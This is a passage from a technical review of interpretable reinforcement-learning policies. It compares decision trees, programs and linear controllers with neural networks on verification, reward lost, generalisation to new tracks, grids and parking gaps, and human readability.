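The tolerance limits the total loss from the starting state, not the harm in any one situation. If the task is to avoid an accident, a tolerance of 0.01 allows one extra accident in every hundred runs, a far higher rate than the VIPER tree's 12 failures in 100 million starts. But users choose the tolerance in advance and know that the tree meets it, while the VIPER tree's failures were found only after an enormous number of tests.

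A tree can sometimes control a model that is too large to solve. In *1–2–3–Go! Policy Synthesis for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes*, Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) solve small versions of a problem, such as a network protocol with two or three participants, and fit a tree to the solutions. The same tree can then control a version with thousands of participants. It usually does well on the versions they could check, but they acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this for versions too large to analyse.

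### What every proof assumes

The first assumption is that the model of the environment is correct. Bastani and colleagues had no equations for Atari Pong, so they could not prove that their tree wins the game and wrote a toy version instead. They argue that such equations are available for most real robots, including the walking robot ATLAS. But equations have constants, such as the mass of the pole, and a proof for one mass does not cover a heavier pole. A verifier can allow for a range of masses by treating the mass as an extra dimension of the starting box, but this makes the boxes larger and false alarms more frequent. VESPA's verifier already rounds the edges of every box outwards so that the computer's small rounding errors cannot invalidate a proof.

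A proof also needs a specification that describes what people want. The ten-step property for cart-pole restricts only the pole's angle, so a policy that drives the cart off the end of the track can satisfy it. König and colleagues' version also limits the cart's position. Manganaris and colleagues describe temporal logics, which are formal languages for requirements over time. In their example, an office robot must keep returning to two offices and must never enter a conference room while people are using it. Such a language makes a requirement precise, but it does not help identify requirements that nobody wrote down, such as not blocking the corridor.

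These proofs assume that the policy's inputs are the true state. If a tree tests whether the pole angle is above 0 and the true angle is 0.005, a sensor error of 0.01 can make the tree take the wrong branch where the proof assumed the right one. If engineers know the largest possible error, a verifier can check both branches for every state within that distance of a threshold. When a network estimates the angle from a camera image, they may not know a limit on the error, and the proof then covers only the part of the system after the estimate. A shield, which overrides a policy's unsafe actions while it runs, needs its own proof and depends on the same sensors.

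## How much reward is lost on hard control tasks

Small, readable policies usually match neural networks on simple control tasks. They tend to score lower on simulated robots with several joints, and they have failed outright on at least one Atari game. A policy's score is hard to interpret without knowing the policy's size and the strength of the network it is compared with, because a large enough tree can copy almost any policy and a weak network is easy to beat.

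### Forty thousand small copies

The broadest evidence comes from the 2025 study in which Kohler and colleagues printed the MountainCar policy quoted earlier. They took trained networks from a public collection and copied each one into 15 classes of small policy:

| Kind of policy | Sizes |
|---|---|
| Linear | One, set by the task |
| Axis-aligned tree | 4, 8, 16, 64 and 128 nodes |
| Oblique tree | 4, 8, 16, 64 and 128 nodes |
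| Small network | Two layers of 2, 4, 8 or 16 neurons |

According to the appendix, each tree can have up to twice as many leaves as its stated number of nodes, so the largest trees may have up to 256 leaves. Kohler and colleagues repeated the copying with different methods and random seeds, producing roughly 40,000 policies. About 35,000 were for eight classic control tasks such as cart-pole and LunarLander, 5,000 for four MuJoCo robots, and 400 for four Atari games whose observations list the objects on the screen. They averaged each policy's return over 100 episodes and rescaled it so that a random agent gets 0 and the teacher gets 1.

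Behaviour cloning, DAgger and Q-DAgger were compared using 50,000 or 100,000 samples each. On the MuJoCo robots, DAgger did better than behaviour cloning. Q-DAgger was not run on these robots, whose teachers output continuous actions. On Atari, Q-DAgger did better than DAgger, and behaviour cloning was not run.

The copies almost always matched their teachers on classic control, but on MuJoCo and Atari the average copy scored lower than its teacher, even with the best imitation method. That average covers all 15 classes, including trees with four nodes and networks with two neurons per layer, so it understates what a well-chosen small policy can do. Kohler and colleagues therefore picked the best policy of each class for each task and ran it for 100 new episodes. Some fairly simple policies reached the score that counts as solving Pong or HalfCheetah, but none solved Seaquest, a submarine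 game with 180 object features and 18 actions.

Kohler and colleagues counted HalfCheetah as solved at a score of 3,000. They had lowered some of the MuJoCo thresholds because they found them too strict. The HalfCheetah network that Ringer and Tokic copied, trained with soft actor-critic (SAC, a common method for continuous actions), scored 8,898. A policy could therefore count as solving the task with about a third of that network's score.

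Small networks tended to score highest on classic control tasks, and trees on Atari games. The students learned to imitate neural networks, which may have given the network students an advantage. This makes the trees' lead on Atari more notable, though it rests on only 400 policies. In Pong, simpler policies solved the game while more complex ones failed. Kohler and colleagues suggest that keeping a policy simple can act as regularisation, stopping the student from fitting accidental details of its training data.

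### Sixteen leaves against a full-size network

Vos and Verwer report exact scores for trees with at most 16 leaves and for DQN and PPO networks trained for 10 million steps. The table shows nine of their 17 tasks, and the tree's score is the better of the DTPO and VIPER results.

| Task | Best tree | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 494 | 306 | 493 |
| Frozen Lake, 8×8 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
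| XOR | 1,000 | 997 | 488 |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Navigation in a 3D grid | 49.3 | 0.0 | 53.2 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Acrobot | −85 | −66 | −79 |
| Pendulum | −207 | −154 | −149 |
| Cart-pole, starting with the pole down | 444 | 599 | 517 |

A tree has the highest average on four of the 17 tasks: the first three in the table and one about rebooting crashed computers. None of these leads is larger than its standard error, so they are effectively ties. On cart-pole, for example, the tree leads by 1 point with a standard error of 6. The best tree and the best network have the same score on two more tasks, and the networks lead on the remaining eleven, sometimes by very little.

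Losses are larger on tasks that need more than 16 leaves. When Vos and Verwer varied the tree size and kept the best of six runs, 16 leaves were enough for a near-optimal score on the pendulum. For the cart-pole task that starts with the pole down, they say in one place that 64 leaves are necessary and in another that at least 128 are.

On Acrobot, the measured loss depends heavily on which network the tree is compared with. The agent has to swing the tip of a two-part arm above a line, and each step costs a point. Ringer and Tokic's tree scored −86, and the network it copied scored −84. Vos and Verwer's tree scored −85, but their DQN needed about 20 fewer steps than the tree. The two groups used different software, so part of that difference may come from the simulators.

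A tree that copies a weak neural network can outscore that network and still do worse than a better-trained one. On LunarLander, Ringer and Tokic's tree scored 233 and the network it copied scored only 149, but the network that Panda and colleagues trained on the same task averaged 245.

### Oblique trees on landers and walkers

The strongest tree scores on harder tasks come from DTSemNet, the network equivalent to an oblique tree. Panda and colleagues published new results in 2026, giving each rival network about as many trainable parameters as the tree. The last column below gives the number of weights and constants in the tree, assuming a full tree of the stated height.

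| Task | Tree | Network | Leaves | Numbers in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 252.5 | 245.0 | 32 | 279 |
| LunarLander, continuous engines | 282.5 | 276.1 | 16 | 423 |
| Zerglings | 15.5 | 10.5 | 64 | 2,079 |
| BipedalWalker | 325.4 | 315.3 | 128 | 15,975 |

These trees lose no reward compared with neural policies that have the same number of parameters. Their lead on discrete LunarLander is smaller than the spread between training runs, but their lead on Zerglings, a StarCraft II task about hunting enemy units, is clear. Matching the number of parameters makes the comparison between the two forms of policy fair, but it does not show how a much larger network would score, which someone deciding whether to give up a neural policy needs to know.

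BipedalWalker is the hardest of the four tasks, and its tree is by far the largest. Each of the 127 tests weighs 24 sensor readings, and each of the 128 leaves holds four linear formulas, one for each motor. To understand how the robot walks, a person would have to understand 512 formulas and when each applies.

### What "no loss" means for HalfCheetah

Bastani and colleagues copied a PPO network for HalfCheetah into a decision tree that scored 4,014, only 4% below the network's 4,189, but the tree has 9,757 nodes (4,878 tests and 4,879 leaves). At 50 tests per page, the tests alone would fill 98 pages. With a torque for each of the six motors in every leaf, the tree contains about 39,000 numbers, while a network with two layers of 64 neurons would need 5,702 for the same robot.

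A tree can keep nearly all of this network's reward, but that tree is too large for anyone to read. The result still has some value for verification, although Bastani and colleagues did not prove any properties of this tree.

The 4% loss is also measured against a teacher with a modest score. Ringer and Tokic's tree, with at most 1,024 leaves, lost 44% of its teacher's score but earned 5,023, about 1,000 points more than the tree that lost 4%. The simulator versions may differ, so the scores are only roughly comparable. Code to Control's HalfCheetah policy, with 84 weights on 14 written features, scored 3,959, so a much smaller policy can earn about as much as the 9,757-node tree.

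### Constant actions

An ordinary tree stores one fixed action in each leaf, so it can produce at most as many different actions as it has leaves. This limit hardly matters in cart-pole, where the only choices are left and right, but it matters a great deal when the correct action changes smoothly with the state. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes using a tree in place of a network that balances a pole with a continuous force. The tree cannot apply a very small force when the pole is almost upright, so the pole keeps rocking within a narrow range and the force keeps switching between left and right.

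A simple case shows how fast the cost grows. Suppose the correct action is $a=kx$, where $x$ lies between −1 and 1, and the tree must always be within $\varepsilon$ of it. Over a leaf of width $w$, the correct action varies by $kw$, so the best single value is wrong by $kw/2$ at both ends. The leaf can therefore be at most $2\varepsilon/k$ wide, and the number of leaves is

$$N_1=\frac{2}{2\varepsilon/k}=\frac{k}{\varepsilon}$$

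With $k=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the tree needs 10 leaves.

Now let the action depend equally on six readings, $a=k(x_1+\dots+x_6)/6$, which has the same range as before. Each leaf of an axis-aligned tree is a six-dimensional box, and the correct action varies across it by $k$ times the average width of its sides. That average can be at most $2\varepsilon/k$. For a given average width, a box has the largest volume when all its sides are equal, so no leaf can cover more than $(2\varepsilon/k)^6$ of the total volume of $2^6$. The tree therefore needs at least

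$$N_6=\left(\frac{k}{\varepsilon}\right)^6$$

leaves, and a regular grid of boxes achieves this number. With the same $k$ and $\varepsilon$, this is a million leaves. An oblique tree that tests the sum of the readings still needs only 10, and a single leaf with a linear formula gives the exact answer with seven numbers.

Panda and colleagues made the same point in 2024, noting that a tree with constant leaves cannot generalise even from a simple linear function. In their experiments with DGT, the oblique trees trained with straight-through gradients, replacing constant leaves with linear ones raised the average return from 132 to 268 on LunarLander with continuous engines and from 78 to 245 on BipedalWalker. The training method and tree height stayed the same within each task, so the leaves account for most of the difference.

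In practice, trees need far fewer leaves than the formula suggests, because they only have to be accurate in states that the agent visits. HalfCheetah has 17 readings, so by the same calculation a tree would need $10^{17}$ leaves, but a tree with 4,879 leaves lost only 4% of the reward. A running robot repeats much the same cycle of positions, so it probably visits only a small fraction of the possible states, and a small error in one torque rarely slows it for long.

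### Several motors, interacting readings and pixels

A tree can also need many more leaves when it controls several motors at once. Suppose each of six motors should copy its own sensor reading to within 0.1. Six separate trees could do this with 10 leaves each, or 60 in total. A single tree needs a leaf for every combination of the six settings, which is again a million. A test that helps control the back thigh also divides the data for the front foot, which may not need that division. A single tree with constant leaves is therefore a poor fit for a robot like HalfCheetah, even apart from the need for smooth torques.

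Some readings may also be useful only in combination. In Pong, the ball's height is of little use without the paddle's height, as with the two coordinates in XOR. More readings allow more such combinations. Panda and colleagues write that copying a network with CART works reasonably well up to about six features when the actions are discrete. Kohler and colleagues likewise found that the number of state variables was the best predictor of how complex their best policies were. This evidence is weak because it covers only 16 tasks, and part of the link arises because linear policies and networks need a weight for every variable.

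Pixel inputs are an extreme case for trees. If the ball in a video game moves one pixel to the right, a different input lights up, and what a tree learned about the old pixel doesn't carry over to the new one. Panda and colleagues consider their trees unsuitable for images, because the trees would need so many leaves that they would lose their advantages. On small images of handwritten digits, their oblique tree of height 8 reached 96% accuracy, compared with 86% for CART. But each of its 255 tests can use 780 pixels, each with its own weight, so the tree has about 199,000 adjustable numbers.

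### Whether a trade-off is necessary

Some researchers argue that policies can be readable without losing any reward. Kohler and colleagues cite two results in support. The 2022 paper on mazes mentioned earlier shows that a small oblique tree can always solve a maze with continuous positions optimally, and a 2018 study by Mania and colleagues found linear policies that solve MuJoCo tasks. In Kohler and colleagues' own experiments on LunarLander, policies could also become simpler, up to a point, without earning less reward.

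These results show that readable policies do not always earn less reward than neural ones, but not that they will match neural policies on any given task. The maze result, for example, is not evidence about Seaquest. The linear policies are also readable only under a loose definition, since one for HalfCheetah has 102 weights, and every motor depends on all 17 readings.

As with the racing programs, each measured loss gives only an upper limit on the reward lost to the limits of the policy class, because it also includes any loss from a failure of the search. *SPOT* calls the search for good tree policies notoriously difficult, and Marton attributes the weakness of trees in reinforcement learning to both their structure and the way they learn.

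In several cases, the training method clearly caused the low score. Bastani and colleagues tested fitted Q iteration, an older method that retrains a decision tree at every step, on their version of cart-pole. It scored 104 out of 200 after 200,000 episodes, although a tree with one test and two leaves can score the full 200. Training also explains why DGT scored lower than DTSemNet on LunarLander, since both methods produced oblique trees of the same size. The cause of VIPER's low score there is less certain, because nobody knows how high an axis-aligned tree with 32 leaves can score.

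On small problems, an exact solver can separate the reward lost by limiting a tree's depth from the reward lost because the training method misses the best tree within that limit. On the 4×4 Frozen Lake, where the best policy of any size scores 1, OMDT's provably best tree of depth 3 scored 0.96 and VIPER's scored 0.67. The depth limit therefore accounts for 0.04 of VIPER's loss and the training method for the other 0.29. No such proof exists for HalfCheetah, so the 3,875 points that Ringer and Tokic's tree lost could come from either source.

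Ensembles give some indirect evidence about that robot. *Solving Offline Reinforcement Learning with Decision Tree Regression* (Koirala and Fleming, 2024) added up the outputs of many ordinary trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. The trees were trained on recordings of expert behaviour, with more weight on actions that led to high returns. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert, the ensembles scored about 91 on HalfCheetah. On three tasks with a 24-joint robotic hand (opening a door, hammering a nail and moving a ball), they scored between 105 and 126.

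These trees have constant leaves and test one feature at a time, so neither restriction prevents good control when there are enough trees. Adding trees together avoids the multiplication in the six-reading example. One tree with 10 leaves can approximate each reading's share of the action, so the sum of six trees needs only 60 leaves to stay within the same error, while a single tree needs a million. But every action is now a sum over the whole ensemble, so a reader can no longer follow one path to one leaf.

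## Whether programs cope better with unfamiliar conditions

Nearly all the returns reported so far were measured in the conditions in which the policy trained. In use, a policy may encounter conditions that differ from training, called out-of-distribution conditions, such as a track with tighter bends, a larger map or a narrower parking space. Researchers have compared how programs and networks perform in such conditions in racing, Karel and parking.

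### The original claim

In 2018, Verma and colleagues claimed that programs cope better than neural networks with unfamiliar tracks in car racing. They trained networks and NDPS programs on one track, tested them on two others of similar difficulty, and then repeated the experiment with a second training track. The programs completed their laps on all four new tracks, while the networks crashed on every one, after average distances of 1.6 to 3.2 kilometres.

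In Karel, Trivedi and colleagues took the staircase and maze programs that LEAPS had found on small grids and ran them on grids of 100×100 cells. Both kept the maximum return of 1.00. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, had the same sensors as the programs but scored 0.00 on the staircase and 0.04 on the maze.

Inala and colleagues offered a reason to expect such results. They wanted policies that learn from tasks with a few repetitions and solve tasks that need more, which they call inductive generalisation. The parking policy described earlier can do this because none of its tests uses the width of the space, so it repeats the same two manoeuvres more times in a tighter space.

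They argue that, for this, a policy class must contain a policy that works in every setting, and a learner must be able to find that policy from limited data. A large network may well meet the first condition, but many choices of weights can fit the training spaces and then behave differently in narrower spaces. A state machine with at most four modes has fewer ways to fit the training spaces by accident.

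### Racing with a more cautious reward

Rajabpour and colleagues re-examined all three cases. For racing, they suspected that the programs survived on new tracks because they drove slowly. The reward at each step is

$$r = V\,(\beta\cos\theta - |\sin\theta| - |d|)$$

where $V$ is the car's speed, $\theta$ is the angle between the car and the track, and $d$ is the distance from the centre line, with the edge of the track at 1. The original networks trained with $\beta=1$. Setting $\beta=0.5$ halves the reward for progress and leaves the two penalties unchanged.

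Suppose the car is 0.3 from the centre line and points 20° away from the direction of the track. With $\beta=1$, the bracket is 0.94 − 0.34 − 0.30 = 0.30, so driving faster raises the reward. With $\beta=0.5$, it is 0.47 − 0.34 − 0.30 = −0.17, so driving faster lowers the reward. The lower $\beta$ still rewards speeding up on a straight but encourages slowing down in bends.

The table gives lap times in minutes and seconds. G-Track-1 is the track that appeared earlier as CG-Speedway-1.

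| Track | Program | Original network | Cautious network | Cautious networks that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 | – |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crash | 1:48 | 76% |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crash | 1:54 | 69% |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 | – |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crash | 3:13 | 100% |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crash | 2:46 | 100% |

Most of the cautious networks generalized to tracks where every original network had crashed. They were also 33 seconds faster than the program on Ruudskogen, so they did not succeed merely by driving very slowly.

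The percentages count only the networks that learned their training track, which were 13 of 30 on G-Track-1 and 4 of 15 on Aalborg. Leaving out the rest is reasonable, because a designer would notice those failures before using the network anywhere else. But it leaves so few networks that the 100% figures are weak evidence. If each network had only a 50% chance of finishing a new track, four out of four would still finish about one time in 16. The original result for programs comes from only three training runs.

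The lower $\beta$ may not explain the whole improvement either. Rajabpour and colleagues took the figures for $\beta=1$ from the 2018 paper instead of training new networks with their own settings, so other differences in training could have helped.

### What PROPEL's results add

Verma and colleagues ran a larger transfer test with the policies from their PROPEL experiments, which had 25 training runs per track. They tested the policies from each of the five tracks on the other four, which gives 20 pairs of training and test tracks. At least half of the programs completed a lap in 10 of the pairs, and at least half of the networks did so in two.

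Eight of these pairs are weak evidence about transfer, because they start from Ruudskogen or Alpine-2, where most of the networks had not learned to drive the training track itself. Programs succeeded in five of the other 12 pairs and networks in two. Programs still did better, but by much less than the 2018 results suggest. No program trained on another track reliably finished Alpine-2, and Verma and colleagues say transfer has much room for improvement.

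The slow controller that PROPEL started from never crashed. Training made the programs 1.6 to 3.3 times as fast on the tracks they were trained on, but they then failed in half of the transfer tests. This fits a conjecture by Rajabpour and colleagues that NDPS and PROPEL programs would also stop transferring to other tracks if the search found programs better suited to the training track.

Speed does not fully explain how well the policies transferred to other tracks. PROPEL's decision trees were about as fast as the networks on G-Track and faster on E-Road, yet they generally transferred better than the networks, though not as well as the programs. The trees also had the advantage of starting from the safe controller.

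In the 2018 paper, Verma and colleagues also simulated faulty sensors by randomly blocking the engine-speed and track-position readings, the two on which the programs depend most. With a 50% chance of blocking, the program drove 1,976 metres on CG-Speedway-1 before crashing, and the network drove 21 metres. On Aalborg, the distances were 1,477 and 71 metres. The network's steering also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 0.60 against 0.13 on the first track, which may have left it less room for error. The 2025 experiments did not repeat this test with cautious networks, so they don't show whether a network that steers more gently would cope as well as the program.

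### Karel through the same sensors

For Karel, Rajabpour and colleagues used the small network described earlier, which receives the programs' sensor readings and its own last action. They ran it on 100×100 grids without further training.

| Task on a 100×100 grid | LEAPS program | Recurrent network | Small network with last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
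| FourCorners | 0.45 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.21 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The small network earned the maximum return on four of the five tasks in all 30 training runs. It needs the last action because the sensors alone can be ambiguous. On the staircase, for example, a robot going up and a robot going down can get identical readings.

A larger grid is not really an unfamiliar condition for this network. Its inputs are four yes-or-no sensor readings and its last action, which has five possible values, so after the first step it can receive at most 80 different inputs. A table with 80 rows could represent the whole policy. A 100×100 maze presents the same inputs as an 8×8 maze, only in longer sequences, whereas a network that sees the whole grid has to process 10,000 cells instead of 64.

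Trivedi and colleagues tested networks with the full view. The ordinary version scored 0.00 on the large staircase and maze, but these scores don't measure transfer from the small grids. Its input layer fits only one grid size, so they had to train it again from scratch on the large grid, where it failed to learn. They could test transfer with a version that accepts any grid size, and its return fell from 1.00 to −0.20 on the staircase and from 0.97 to 0.01 on the maze.

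Programs also fail on larger grids if they lack the right loop. In TopOff, the robot has to add a marker to every marker in the bottom row. The small grid has about three markers in that row on average, and LEAPS found a program that does the job three times. Its return fell from 0.81 to 0.21 on the large grid. A program that Trivedi and colleagues wrote by hand would work at any width:

```
while front is clear:
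    if marker here: put marker
    move
```

The language can therefore express a general solution, but LEAPS did not find it. For Harvester, LEAPS produced a plain list of actions with no loops, which earned no reward on the large grid.

In another test, Trivedi and colleagues kept the grid small but trained on only some of the possible arrangements of markers. The table shows the return on all arrangements after training on either all of them or 5% of them.

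| Policy | TopOff, all | TopOff, 5% | Harvester, all | Harvester, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAPS program | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| VIPER tree | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Network with full view | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Recurrent network | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

On TopOff, the program and the tree kept most of their return, while both networks lost more than half of theirs. On Harvester, the program lost almost all of its return, while the recurrent network kept nearly all of its own. The Harvester figures are hard to interpret because 5% of its $2^{36}$ arrangements is over three billion, far more than any training run could visit. Chance differences between the five runs may matter as much as the restriction to 5%. Although the tree has no loops, it lost a smaller share of its return than the other policies on TopOff and a modest share on Harvester.

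### Two ways to score parking

In the parking task, the gap between the two parked cars was 12.0 to 13.5 units in training and 11.0 to 12.0 in the test. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines with the method of Inala and colleagues, and 15 DQN networks. They ran every policy from 100 starting positions in each gap range.

| Measure | State machines, training | State machines, test | DQN, training | DQN, test |
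|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of starts solved | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Share of policies that solved all 100 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

In the narrow gaps, the networks solved slightly more test starts on average, but none solved every one. Two of the 30 state machines solved every start, while the other 28 solved only about 10% on average. The networks' successes were spread more evenly across policies.

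The state machines also had a smaller drop from training to test, 0.10 compared with 0.68 for the networks. But a policy that does badly in training can drop only a little, and one that never left the parking space would not drop at all.

Two perfect machines out of 30 is also a small number. If each network had the same chance of being perfect, a batch of 15 would contain no perfect networks about 36% of the time.

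The case for state machines is stronger if one first discards every policy that failed from any training start, as a careful user would. This leaves six networks and two state machines. None of the networks solved all the narrow gaps, but apparently both state machines did. A perfect training record was therefore a good sign for state machines but not for networks, though this comparison involves only eight policies. The drawback is that few training runs produce a state machine worth using.

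The learners also had different help. The state machines' teacher plans its manoeuvres with equations for the car's motion, while DQN must learn how the car responds by trial and error. Rajabpour and colleagues had to write a reward for DQN because the original task had only a goal and a safety check. Their reward subtracts points at every step, and they do not report trying one that favours caution, although they tried one for racing.

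A network seems able to represent a solution to the task. Rajabpour and colleagues point out that even a decision tree could express the back-and-forth manoeuvre if its inputs included the car's last action. However, they could not find a network that learned to handle the training gaps and then reliably handled narrower ones.

### Inputs, optimisation and size

Rajabpour and colleagues attribute much of the difference in Karel to the policies' inputs. A network typically uses every input it receives, including any that happen to correlate with the right action during training. For example, a network given the whole of a small grid could learn to turn left in one particular cell because the wall always starts there. This rule earns full reward in training but is useless on a larger grid, and a policy given only the neighbouring cells cannot learn it.

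The inputs alone do not explain the result, because the recurrent network had the same sensors and failed. Rajabpour and colleagues attribute its failure to its more complex design, which is harder to train. Their own network chooses actions using a single hidden layer of 32 units. They also tried 216 combinations of training settings and chose one based on its return on the small grids, so careful tuning may explain part of their network's success. The experiment does not separate the effects of size, memory and tuning.

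Defenders of programs can reply that a program search often limits the inputs by itself. In the racing task, for example, the acceleration program from NDPS ignores 27 of the 29 sensors that the network receives. To get the same effect with a network, someone has to know which sensors to remove. This reply is weaker for Karel, where the language's designer had already chosen the sensors.

Neural networks were better than programs at raising the return on the training track, which led them to drive at speeds that suited only that track. A designer who expects unfamiliar tracks can change the reward to encourage caution, but this added 23 seconds per lap on G-Track-1 and 35 on Aalborg. The programs drove cautiously even without such a reward, because the search could not find faster ones. Their caution is useful on a new track, but it is a side effect of weaker optimisation, and a better search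 might remove it.

All these tests change the surroundings or the sensors, but the car or robot still responds to actions as it did in training. Programs can also fail when the physics changes, as some of the Flappy Bird programs described earlier did even after an optimiser had refitted their constants.

### A maze that needs a queue

Rajabpour and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks are too easy to reveal any advantage programs may have, and they propose tasks that need a data structure which networks struggle to learn. Their example is a maze with few walls. In the ordinary Karel maze, the robot always has a wall beside it, so it can reach the exit by following the wall on its right, which takes no memory. With wider corridors and open areas, that rule can fail, and the robot needs to keep track of where it has been.

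They used FunSearch, the evolutionary method described earlier, with a language model of 32 billion parameters, to write a Python policy for mazes of 20×20 cells. After 21 rounds it produced breadth-first search, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths:

1. Put the robot's cell in a queue.
2. Take the cell at the front of the queue. If it is the goal, return the route that led there.
3. Otherwise, add its open neighbours to the back of the queue, leaving out any that the search has already seen.
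4. Repeat from step 2.

Nearer cells always enter the queue before more distant ones, so the first route to reach the goal is as short as possible. The program earned the maximum return of 1.00 on 20×20 and 100×100 mazes. A recurrent network trained with PPO averaged 0.09 on the small mazes and 0.11 on the large ones, over 30 training runs.

The program and the network seem to have had different information. The program reads the complete map of walls and the position of the goal, and the language model's prompt included instructions for getting both. The network appears to have received only the robot's local sensor readings and its last action. This is the reverse of the original Karel comparison, in which the networks with the full view did badly. It is just as hard to interpret, because the inputs differ as well as the form of the policy.

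Breadth-first search also examines cells in an order that a robot could not follow directly, because the next cell in the queue may be on the far side of the maze. A program with a map can jump to that cell, but a robot that senses only its neighbouring cells would have to travel back and forth. Rajabpour and colleagues acknowledge this and mention iterative deepening as better suited to a walking robot, but they did not test a program that uses it. In iterative deepening, the robot explores every path up to a certain length, using a stack to back up along each one, and then starts again with a longer limit.

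The network had hardly learned the small mazes, so its low score on the large ones is not a failure of transfer. Breadth-first search also probably appeared many times in the language model's training text, while the network started with no knowledge of algorithms.

FunSearch ran only once, so this experiment can't show how often it would find such a program. But the program uses breadth-first search, which finds a route on any finite map that has one, so a reader who recognises the algorithm knows without testing that it can handle larger mazes. A network trained on examples offers no comparable assurance. Researchers could give the network the map, or restrict the program to the robot's local sensors, to find out how much of the difference in scores comes from the queue and how much from the map.

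## Whether people can read these policies

Researchers hope that trees and short programs will give readers the kind of insight that programmers get from breadth-first search. But a short policy can still be hard to follow, and readers may find a long policy easy to use if they take it one step at a time.

### One action or the whole policy

The two kinds of effort that Lipton distinguishes, working out one action and taking in the whole policy, can differ enormously.

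| Policy | Working out one action | Taking in the whole policy |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced tree of depth 10 | 10 tests | 1,023 tests and 1,024 leaves |
| Linear policy with three readings and three actions | 9 multiplications, 9 additions and a comparison of three scores | 12 numbers |
| Breadth-first search in a 100×100 maze | Possibly thousands of cells | Four steps of a standard algorithm |

A balanced decision tree of depth $d$ contains $2^d-1$ tests, but choosing one action uses only $d$ of them. An extra level therefore adds one test to each decision and roughly doubles the size of the tree. If a person takes five seconds per test, they can work out one action of a depth-10 tree in 50 seconds, but reading all 1,023 tests takes about 85 minutes.

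The linear policy uses all 12 of its numbers for every action, so anyone who has worked out one action has read the whole policy. They may still not understand its strategy, as with the MountainCar policy at the beginning. Breadth-first search has the opposite problem to the deep tree. A programmer can understand the whole algorithm in a minute but would need hours to work out a single move by hand.

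Researchers sometimes confuse the effort of working out one action with the effort of keeping track of the whole policy. When Kohler and colleagues introduced INTERPRETER, they wrote that VIPER's deep trees are not simulatable because people cannot do the computations themselves. But VIPER's 769-node tree for Pong has at most 16 levels, so a person can work out any of its actions with 16 comparisons or fewer, and the difficulty is in keeping track of all 384 tests.

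Lipton's definition depends on what counts as a "reasonable" time, which he admits is subjective. He expects the limits of human cognition to keep disagreement about it within several orders of magnitude. That range is too wide to help much here, because the trees in this literature differ in size by only about three orders of magnitude, from three tests for cart-pole to 4,878 for HalfCheetah.

A designer can also shorten the whole policy by making each action harder to compute. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) presents ICCT, the tree method for continuous actions mentioned earlier, which lets the designer choose how many features each leaf's formula may use. A leaf that uses no features stores a constant, while one that uses every feature needs 24 weights per motor for a robot with 24 readings. A limit of two or three keeps the arithmetic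 short, and one such leaf can replace many constant ones. The paper justifies this choice partly by the common view that sparse trees and linear controllers are interpretable.

Predicting an agent's behaviour over a whole episode is harder still. Kohler and colleagues (2025) note that a human operator might have to read a policy many times before an episode ends. With the depth-10 tree, 500 steps of cart-pole would take 5,000 tests. The reader would also have to calculate where each push takes the cart and pole, which the policy does not describe.

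### Studies with people

Researchers can measure simulatability by giving people a model and an input and asking for the output. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) did this with multiple-choice questions about mathematical formulas. It also included questions about how a formula behaves when one variable changes within an interval. Such questions would suit policies well, since someone overseeing a cart-pole agent may want to know whether its push changes as the pole tips further. There is no standard procedure, though. In an earlier study, people estimated a linear model's output, and the researchers measured how far off they were.

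Most of the evidence comparing trees with equations comes from classification. According to Kohler and colleagues, studies from 2010 and 2011 by Freitas, Martens, Verbeke and their co-authors show that people understand decision trees more easily than models built from equations, such as linear models, oblique trees and networks. They also cite 1999 work by Lavrač as evidence that people rate models of the same kind differently depending on their size. These results may not carry over fully to policies, because a policy's actions affect which states come next, while a classifier's answers usually don't affect its later inputs.

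In a study in the INTERPRETER paper, 19 machine-learning practitioners rated four kinds of readable policy for Pong: INTERPRETER's Python trees, logical rules from NUDGE, rule sets from SCoBots, and polynomial equations from INSIGHT. They rated how well they could tell which inputs mattered, how the policy used them, and whether it chose the right action for the right reasons. INTERPRETER scored highest on all three, and NUDGE came second.

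This is modest evidence that specialists prefer INTERPRETER's code to three alternatives in one game. Participants judged their own understanding, and the study did not test it by asking them to predict actions. Kohler and colleagues call for a more diverse group of users, including people outside machine learning.

People's ratings can be a poor guide to what they have understood. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested whether five kinds of explanation helped people predict a model's outputs on text and tabular data. Only two clearly did. LIME, which approximates a model near a single input, helped only with tabular data, and the paper's own Prototype method helped people predict how the model would respond to a changed input. People's ratings of the explanations did not appear to predict how much the explanations helped. This weakens the case for relying on ratings like those in the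 INTERPRETER study, though it does not show that reading a tree is useless, because a tree is the policy itself and the study tested explanations that accompanied a model.

*ReShap* describes a study in which 50 people saw states from the game MsPacman, along with a decision tree copied from a PPO network, and had to predict which action the tree would choose. The researchers recorded participants' accuracy and response times over four trials, then asked participants to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

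The paper's own example shows how little this task requires. In one state, $F_{13}$ is 6.81, $F_7$ is 0 and $F_{11}$ is 11.71:

1. Is $F_{13}$ at most 0.81? No, so go right.
2. Is $F_7$ at most 1.97? Yes, so go left.
3. Is $F_{11}$ at most 20.08? Yes, so go left and take action 7.

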